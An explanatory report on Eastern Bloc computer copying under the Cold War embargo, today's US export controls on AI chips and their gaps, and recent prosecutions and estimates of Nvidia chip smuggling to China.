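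The American Economic Association reports that East Germany's industrial spying returned about 10 billion euros a year in total. The last head of its foreign intelligence service put the service's yearly operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche Marks, which would make the spying very profitable. But nobody has established the full cost, and the estimate of returns covers all of industry, including chemicals and machine-building, so it is little help in judging whether copying computers was profitable.

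### Did copying lock the Bloc into old designs?

Critics of the decision to copy IBM argue that it guaranteed that the Bloc would stay behind. A team can't copy a computer until the original exists, and then needs several years to do it. Meanwhile, users write programs and train staff for the copies they already have. Switching to a new architecture would waste that investment, so the next generation has to copy the Western firm too. The CIA expected the Bloc to be committed to IBM's architecture for this reason, and thought the Bloc would need about seven years to recover what it had spent on Ryad.

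The commitment also gave IBM some unintended control over Eastern computing. IBM was moving parts of its operating systems out of ordinary programs and into microcode, which it kept secret. The analysts expected that the Soviet Union would have to spy on IBM directly just to keep Soviet machines compatible.

The Ryad programme hurt other designs. Poland had its own successful line of computers, the Odra, built under a British licence, and preferred it to Ryad. According to the CIA, growing Soviet pressure to take a larger part in Ryad was reducing Poland's chances of selling Odras to its neighbours.

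The argument for copying is that the Bloc's own designs would have left it further behind. Before Ryad, Soviet factories made many incompatible models, and users altered their machines so much that even two computers of the same model often could not share programs. Soviet engineers often got poor results when they departed from proven Western designs, as with the unreliable ES-1050. The Elbrus-1, the Soviet Union's most ambitious computer of the late 1970s, could in theory have up to ten processors working together, but all but one of the machines known to a CIA informant had a single processor. The CIA's analysts suspected that its designers had no operating system that could manage more than two.

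Mikhail Kartsev's M-10, which the analysts do not trace to any Western model, performed more than five million operations per second and may have been the most powerful computer in the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Soviet designers could evidently build a fast machine, but they seldom produced a whole family of machines with reliable parts and plenty of software, which copying IBM was supposed to provide.

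The lock-in argument also does not easily explain why the Bloc lagged so far behind. The Western companies that succeeded with IBM's architecture were copying too, and some followed IBM's internal designs more closely than the Ryad engineers did. Copying meant that the Bloc could not lead, but the most likely reason for a delay of seven or eight years is the state of its factories.

### The embargo or the planned economy?

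The CIA's 1985 list of reasons for the Soviet lag does not mention export controls. The analysts blamed a planning system that could not adjust when a design changed, which left factories short of components. They also blamed managers who had quotas to meet and little reason to risk anything new. Design institutes worked apart from factories, so factories sometimes received products they could not make without a redesign. Secrecy kept teams from learning what others had already done, and military software projects fell behind partly because too few experienced programmers had security clearance.

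The omission doesn't prove the embargo was harmless. The same analysts thought the Soviet Union could narrow a particular gap, at least for a while, by obtaining a complete Western or Japanese factory. But the best evidence on that comes from a factory it did obtain.

In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, that made plated-wire memory, which stores bits in a thin magnetic film on wires. The contract included enough documentation for Soviet engineers to build more plants like it. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, more than the equivalent plants in Japan. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of its capacity, because the Soviet metals it used were of poor quality.

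No embargo blocked that plant, so the shortfall must have come from the Soviet side. It is only one plant, and new factories often start slowly, though rarely that slowly. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory in the year it delivered the plant, so the Soviet Union had also bought a technology that its supplier was abandoning.

Smuggling did help Eastern Bloc factories make magnetic cores, the tiny rings that stored data in the early Ryads. The factories had lacked the equipment to make the cores small enough, which limited how much memory a machine could have. The CIA found that illegally acquired presses and test machines made larger memories possible in the models developed after 1974.

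Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret. East Germany and the Soviet Union faced the same embargo and had similar planning systems, but the East German ES-1040 was reliable, while users of the Soviet ES-1020 and ES-1030 complained of overheating and breakdowns. This suggests that planning alone did not determine quality. However, the CIA attributed East Germany's success with IBM's software to its close cooperation with West German manufacturers, so East Germany may have had better access to Western technology.

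The allies relaxed their controls on computers in the 1970s, but that doesn't settle the matter either. The lag in mainframes stayed at seven to eight years through the decade, which could mean that the embargo made little difference. However, the United States went on blocking the sale of chipmaking equipment and manufacturing know-how, so the relaxation did not test the controls that mattered most.

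If espionage mainly made up for blocked trade, it should have helped most in the branches where East Germany imported least compared with West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson found no such pattern in their study of East Germany. But low imports could have had many causes besides the embargo, such as a shortage of hard currency, so this is only weak evidence that espionage did more than make up for blocked trade.

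The effect of secrecy is the hardest to separate from the rest, because smuggling added to the secrecy. A factory working from stolen documents could not discuss them openly, and an institute that did not know what the intelligence services had already obtained might repeat the work. None of the estimates measures the resulting losses.

The American figures for the lag show only the combined effect of these causes, and the VPK's savings figures leave out everything that went wrong after a document arrived. Cases of individual factories are more informative because they show what happened once they got the missing equipment. They suggest that poor materials, planning and quality control explain most of the shortfall in quantity, while the embargo mattered more for the precision equipment that Soviet industry could not make itself.

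### After 1989

In 1989, West German industry was still nearly three times as productive as East German industry. On 1 July 1990 East Germany adopted the Deutsche Mark, and its customers could use it to pay for Western computers. Robotron stopped making its VAX copies the same year.

The speed of the collapse is weak evidence of how good the copies were. Once VAXes were for sale, customers who had bought a K 1840 because they could not get a VAX no longer had a reason to buy even a faithful copy. KFKI coped better because by then it earned most of its income from software, and there was still demand for its skill with DEC's systems.

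## What do today's controls on AI chips restrict, and what do they leave open?

CoCom's members agreed on a common list, which each country enforced itself. Today's controls on AI chips come mostly from one office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Commerce Department. BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, loosened the computer limits in 1994. It introduced the AI chip controls in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since. A Chinese company now has almost no chance of getting a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, but it can apply to buy an older chip that is still powerful, and it can rent the best chips in American data centres without a licence.

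### How BIS measures a chip

BIS sorts chips by two figures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the definitions. The first is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can do in a second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and running a neural network consists mostly of repeating this step. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately, as they are on manufacturers' data sheets. The bit length is the size of the numbers, and if a chip handles several sizes, the one that gives the highest TPP is used. Like CoCom's processing data rate, TPP is roughly a count of the bits a processor handles in a second.

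Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors that factories have used for their best chips since the 2010s.

Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, is an example. Nvidia lists it at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, assuming the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zeros. BIS uses the rate without skipping, 989.5 trillion. That rate already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Dividing the TPP by the chip's area, 814 square millimetres, gives a performance density of about 19.4.

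| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The H200 has more than three times the total processing performance that places a chip in the upper group. Exporters need a licence to send chips in that group to China and many other countries.

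The density figure is meant to stop designers from splitting a big chip into small ones. If Nvidia cut an H200 into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 3,958, under the 4,800 limit, and a customer could wire them back together. But each would still have a density of 19.4, so all four would stay in the upper group.

BIS added density in 2023 because its 2022 rule had failed. That rule covered a chip only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but had slower links. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) describes them as designed for the Chinese market to comply with the rule. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test and covered both chips.

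Nvidia then made the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 on the same area of silicon as the H200. Its density is about 2.9, so it falls just below every threshold in the table. But TPP doesn't measure memory, and the H20 had very fast memory, which matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users. BIS required a licence for the H20 in 2025 for that reason, and its newer rules for China also include a memory limit.

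### Where the chips can go

Under the 2023 rule, an exporter needs a licence to send upper-group chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters came to doubt that this requirement still applied after May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of rules from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the older requirement still stood. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) traces it to November 2023.

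In November 2026 BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced, and added five countries to those where chip exports need a licence whoever the buyer is. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a high risk of diversion. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres there without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments.

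The controls also cover foundries, because a Chinese designer could otherwise order an AI chip from a factory in Taiwan and describe it as something else. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip until the evidence shows otherwise. The November rule gave designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to overturn this presumption.

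### Tools, memory and named firms

A country that can't buy AI chips can try to make them, so BIS also restricts the goods used to make them. Its licence rules cover many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. They also cover far less specialised goods if the exporter knows the goods are going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" means having three-dimensional transistors at what the industry calls 16 or 14 nanometres and below.

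BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this to high-bandwidth memory. The test is again a density, with a limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3 memory moves about 800 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives about 7. The rule covers memory sold separately. Memory mounted beside a processor counts as part of that processor, so a Chinese buyer who can legally buy the processor gets the memory with it.

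According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the same rule created eight new control categories for memory, chipmaking equipment and related software, and revised eight others. It also extended American authority over goods made abroad. A machine that a foreign company builds in another country can need an American licence if its makers relied on American technology. This goes further than the authority the United States claimed in CoCom's day over resold American components.

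BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutes to which exporters may not send American goods without a licence. BIS added 140 names on the day it announced the memory rule, according to Friedman and O'Casey (2024), *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*.

A listed company can get around a list of names by setting up a subsidiary that isn't on it. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover companies at least half owned by listed firms, but suspended it within weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The suspension matters less for AI chips, where the headquarters test already covers Chinese subsidiaries, than for the ordinary equipment and parts that a chip factory needs.

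### What the allies do

US allies have had little need for their own rules on AI chips, because the leading sellers, Nvidia and AMD, are American. The allies matter more for chipmaking tools. In 2023 the Netherlands, home of the lithography firm ASML, began requiring licences to export ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. It had never licensed the export of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year. In return, BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and some thirty other countries from parts of the rules under which it claims authority over foreign-made tools.

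South Korea and Taiwan did not get that exemption. Two South Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the United States controls their sales to China through its own rule. Taiwan added the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in 2025.

Elsewhere, BIS relies on pressure. In the November rule, it threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export system. The threat is aimed mostly at countries that buy chips, such as Malaysia, and it may persuade governments that would never have voluntarily joined a committee like CoCom.

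### The H200 goes on sale to China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse any application to send an H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory speed of 4,800. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000, so BIS probably chose the limits to include it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 40,000, far above the limit.

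The exporter must certify that the chip is already on sale in the United States, that there are enough chips for Chinese orders not to delay any American customer, and that sales to China will not take factory capacity from chips meant for Americans. The seller's total shipments to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The buyer in China must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

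An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples of every shipment. Taiwanese factories make these chips, so they now cross the Pacific for testing and then cross back. According to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026), an automated digest of news reports, the United States collects a 25 per cent tariff on the way. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the detour lets the government tax the chips as imports.

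The easier terms apply only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for its subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial. This limit makes more sense if the aim was to keep sales countable, since every chip has to pass through an American laboratory first. It is harder to explain as a way to monitor the chips, since American officials can probably inspect a building in Malaysia more easily than one in Beijing.

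How carefully BIS reviews the applications is in dispute. The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter.

### A buyer with an empty office

One of the approved companies was New Matrix, which BIS cleared in 2026 to build H200s into servers. Reporters from The New York Times went to its registered address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, and found an empty building with wires hanging where the lights should have been (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026, also published in Turkish as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*). The directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it, according to a Taiwanese summary by 彭 (2026), *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*.

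New Matrix was about 17 months old. Chinese corporate records linked its owners to Wise Road, a private equity fund that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a cover for companies connected with the fund, though no government has confirmed that. In September, The New York Times had raised similar doubts about Maginfra, another approved firm.

The January rule depends on the buyer to screen its customers, and it is hard to see how officials could have judged New Matrix's screening when reporters couldn't find the company. Even for small computers, the 1974 American rule made the seller's staff visit the machine every month. The empty office doesn't prove that anyone misused a chip, since a young company may register an address before it moves in. Nobody has published how many chips New Matrix was allowed or whether it received any.

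The suspended rule on affiliates might have stopped the sale. It would have automatically extended Wise Road's restrictions to New Matrix if the fund owned at least half of the company. Published reports describe a link between New Matrix's owners and the fund but don't give its size.

So far the Chinese government seems to have limited these sales more than the American government has. Mills, citing the Times, writes that Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale H200 imports and that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November 2026. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips have presumably already cleared American export controls. According to AiSeek, H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July. Both figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with each other.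 If Beijing changed its mind, it could release a very large number of chips at once.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can also use chips it doesn't possess by running its programs over a network on chips in another country's data centre. For most of the period since 2022 this was legal on any scale. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS held that selling computing power over a network was not an export because it transferred no goods, software or technology.

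The November 2026 rule changes this for data centres outside the United States. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS also requires an operator to get a licence if it takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Operators that already had such customers when the rule came out on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

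Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 300 Blackwell B200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, whose combined TPP was about 32 million. A single data centre just below the threshold could have trained V3, but would have needed nearly three times as long.

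A customer could try to spread its work over several sites that each stay below 12 million. To prevent this, BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to share work and copy data as one unit. Unlinked sites are less useful for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but they would work well for running finished models, since each site can answer its own users. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

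BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it judged them less of a threat. But the same chips that rank videos can also train language models, so an operator can't use the exemption honestly without knowing what its customer is running. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is a very large user of both kinds of program.

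BIS will review licence applications under the new requirement case by case, whereas it presumes refusal when a Chinese company wants to own the same chips abroad. The rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's announcement (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Its authorship may help explain why the November rule is so much stricter in tone than the H200 rule of ten months earlier.

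### Data centres on American soil

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. When a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, nothing leaves the country, and the old opinion that computing power is not an export still applies. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimated that about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips comes this way (Rogelberg 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). ByteDance accounts for most of that, and the group expected it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026.

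The number of chips is very uncertain, somewhere between 10,000 and 200,000. But even 10,000 Blackwells have a combined TPP of about 400 million, more than thirty times the amount that would need a licence in Malaysia. Some of this computing power may have little to do with Chinese AI research, since ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's American business.

Chinese companies have probably preferred to rent chips in other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States, an explanation that Rogelberg takes from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. This is also an argument for leaving the gap open, since Washington can see who rents chips in Virginia and cut them off, which it can't do with chips in Shenzhen. But a Chinese lab that trains a model in Virginia can download it, and cutting off the lab's access afterwards would not get the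 model back.

### Chinese owners, American addresses

The headquarters test also leaves a route open through companies that have Chinese owners but are based elsewhere. Josh Boswell's CBS News investigation, *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (25 November 2026), identified two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. Some of the companies then leased or sold chips to firms in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's report on the findings, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

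When Nvidia sells chips to a company in California, export law generally does not apply until someone sends them abroad. The rules then depend on where the recipient and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Before 19 November 2026, a shipment to a Malaysian-owned firm in Malaysia needed no licence. It does now, so the new rule closes much of the second step.

A Chinese-owned company can still take the first step, which is to buy the best chips for use inside the United States. Some of these firms might also benefit from the exemption for American companies in the five new licence countries. A business run from California and owned by Chinese individuals, with no parent company in China, could argue that its headquarters are American. BIS now expects exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect Chinese ownership, which should make that argument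 harder. Whether the argument fails will depend on how BIS treats owners who are individuals rather than companies.

A second CBS investigation, in early December, was about a company much closer to Nvidia. CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported that one of Nvidia's main partners is partly Chinese-owned and works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. A partly Chinese-owned company can still have its headquarters and parent outside China, in which case the test does not cover it.

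### Why sell at all?

BIS justified the H200 rule by the benefits of American leadership in AI. The rule's conditions on supply imply that exporting an older chip is harmless if Americans can get all the chips they want. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants "extremely selective" controls in general. He argues that broad controls push other countries to build their own chips and cost American firms the revenue that pays for research.

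Mills reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers reached 41 per cent. These figures seem to support Huang, but any effective embargo would produce a fall like this, because customers who can't get the best product buy the next best. China's response to Washington's offer of the H200 is a better test. If selling chips weakened China's wish to replace them, Beijing should have let the H200 in, but it has held most of the chips back. China appears to be building its own industry whether or not Nvidia may sell there, which weakens Huang's argument about incentives but not his argument about revenue.

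For now Chinese chips are considerably weaker than American ones, and BIS bases its case for restriction on that gap. It fears that advanced computing will help China with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's report, told Fortune that American chips were "still the best thing they can get their hands on". On this view every H200 sold to China adds to its total computing power, whatever Chinese factories make, and the cap of half of American sales would allow a great many H200s.

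Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He called remote access a deliberate feature of the earlier policy. If he is right that the two are nearly equivalent, the 2022 and 2023 rules left most of the chips' benefits available to anyone willing to rent them. But an owner can't lose access when a foreign government changes its rules, and can work on military projects without relying on a foreign operator.

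CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke to officials several times a day and led a lobbying campaign that prevailed over national security objections.

### Bills in Congress

The November rule depends on how BIS interprets a 2018 law, and for more than a decade the bureau had interpreted its powers over cloud computing the opposite way. A company that lost business could challenge the change in court. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would settle the question by writing control over remote use into law. It would also give BIS a firmer basis for any rule on data centres in the United States.

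The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the same month, would let Congress review and block licensed exports of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. An earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. The Senate attached it to the annual defence bill in 2025 and negotiators removed it, but the supply conditions in the H200 rule do something similar.

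House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Any bill that has not passed both houses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

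## Are banned AI chips being smuggled and relabelled?

A Chinese buyer who can't get a chip under licence, and doesn't want to rent one, can pay someone to smuggle one in. Since October 2025 at least two men and one company have pleaded guilty in American courts over schemes to send Nvidia hardware to China. Outside analysts think smugglers had moved several hundred thousand chips there by the end of 2025. Smugglers have mostly lied about who was buying the hardware rather than relabelling it, though in one American case workers covered Nvidia's name with an invented brand.

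### An invented brand

In December 2025 the US government announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a smuggling ring operating inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty that October, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Hsu received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who both pleaded not guilty.

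The Wire China, a business magazine, reconstructed the scheme from court documents. In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 H100 baseboards from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight chips, so he paid at least $22,500 a chip. He told Lenovo the chips were for an American customer, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore, then to Hong Kong.

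Hsu's second order was for 300 baseboards, with 2,400 chips, at $55.6 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the buyer was an AI company in Thailand, but the real buyer was a Hong Kong logistics company. In February 2025 BIS agents in Atlanta stopped the first shipment.

After that the ring tried relabelling chips at warehouses around New York, where, investigators allege, Gong gave workers instructions through a group chat. The workers covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that did not exist. (The Department of Justice says they took the Nvidia labels off.) The export papers described the goods as "adapters", and the shipments went to Canada, probably on their way to China. Investigators found five cases of chips going through these warehouses.

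In May 2025 BIS learned of pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. It sent an undercover agent and then quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and offered a $1 million ransom, but wanted to see the goods before paying. Prosecutors allege that Yuan organised the inspection. Investigators watched on camera as the inspectors opened boxes of SANDKYAN products and compared the contents with photographs of Nvidia-labelled boards. An associate paid the ransom into a government-controlled bank account. When the smugglers came with three lorries the next day, agents detained the goods.

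Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, uses Hsu's plea agreement to estimate that 1,776 chips reached China, about a quarter of the number he had agreed to buy. On the day the government announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, so a Chinese company would soon be able to apply for some of the same chips legally.

### Whom did the label fool?

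The SANDKYAN label only had to disguise the chips between a New York warehouse and the Chinese border. It might fool people who handled the shipment without switching anything on, such as a courier's clerk or a customs officer who opened one box. An unknown brand was consistent with a declaration of "adapters", whereas Nvidia's name would have raised questions. The buyers knew they had paid for Nvidia chips, and their inspectors ignored the new name.

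The Hungarians put the TPA name on their computers after DEC's processors had crossed the border, and it stayed on for as long as the computers were in use. The computers also contained a good deal of Hungarian hardware, whereas nobody added anything to the SANDKYAN boards or tried to sell a SANDKYAN product. The American case was therefore physical relabelling but hardly rebranding.

Prosecutors in the American and Taiwanese cases have not accused anyone of selling smuggled Nvidia chips in China as a domestic design. Sellers there would have little reason to do so. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, so dealers don't need to hide the chips' origin from the police, and the Nvidia name is what makes the chips expensive. A Chinese chipmaker might relabel them to exaggerate its progress, but that would be more a fraud on investors or the state than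 a way around an embargo.

### Dummy servers

The largest American case involves Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send its servers to China without a licence, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, and its chief executive said the three had deceived it.

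Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*) to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, 2026, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial has moved to March 2027, though the only source for that date is Patel (2026), *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Chang was a fugitive when the government announced the charges. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang knew.

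Prosecutors say that the defendants had a company in South-East Asia order Super Micro's servers. The servers, often assembled in the United States, went to Taiwan and then to this company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

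Purchases on that scale worried Super Micro's compliance staff, who put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that Chang then arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers. The defendants also allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replica servers for an audit in August 2025, and set out thousands of these replicas over the whole scheme.

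Some of the dummies were used again for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors say that before the inspectors came, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras filmed them.

The New York smugglers put a false name on real chips, while the smugglers in this case put genuine-looking labels on fake servers. Both tricks depended on inspectors reading the labels without turning the machines on. Even monthly visits, which the United States once required for small computers sold to the East, would have found a warehouse full of what looked like the right servers.

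### An Nvidia manager in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a chip that needs a licence for export to China. One was an Nvidia manager and two had worked for Super Micro. Stan (2026) reported in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* that eight are charged with breach of trust and forgery, while the ninth allegedly took money from a distributor in a separate matter. No court has convicted anyone.

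Seventy-four servers reached China, according to prosecutors cited in ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Fifty travelled through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and 8 went to Japan and then Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs stopped another 56, which had been declared as bound for Japan. A B300 server normally holds eight chips, so about 590 chips got through. 王 (2026), in the Central News Agency report *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, puts the unlawful profit at more than NT$600 million, which is over NT$8 million (roughly US$250,000) for each server delivered.

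Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary had quite strict checks on paper. It sold B300 servers only to buyers on an approved list, who had to sign a promise not to resell them to customers in places such as China, and orders of eight or more required an on-site inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reported that a trading firm called Flying Tiger got onto the list and declared that it would install all 130 servers in Taiwan. It ordered through a distributor rather than directly from Super Micro.

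*意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese television network 三立新聞網, describes how the group allegedly used a false lease and made a server room look as if it was running. ABC News also reports fake websites. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager, whose surname is also Chang, the "key figure" because he authorised the release of the chips. They want the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others, compared with the 15 years Werner Bruchhausen received in America in the 1980s.

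*Nvidia pressed Taiwan over indicted manager* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia told Taiwanese officials it disagreed with the charges against its manager, and that it asked the chipmaker TSMC for advice, but TSMC declined.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an influential estimate of chip smuggling to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about a tenth of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

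Epoch AI's study, published in April 2026, is more detailed and covers 2024 and 2025. Smuggled chips differ in speed, so it converts them into the number of H100s that would do the same work. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, and roughly 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

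The analysts made their estimate in two ways and combined the results. In the first, they added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists had reported as diverted or missing, which came to about 157,000, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. They lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent is discovered, most likely about a quarter. The median was 530,000.

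For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of dealers in China, between 38 and 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each one sells in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. They then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave a median of 700,000 chips. Averaging two skewed ranges raises the median, which is why the combined figure of 660,000 is closer to the higher of the two estimates.

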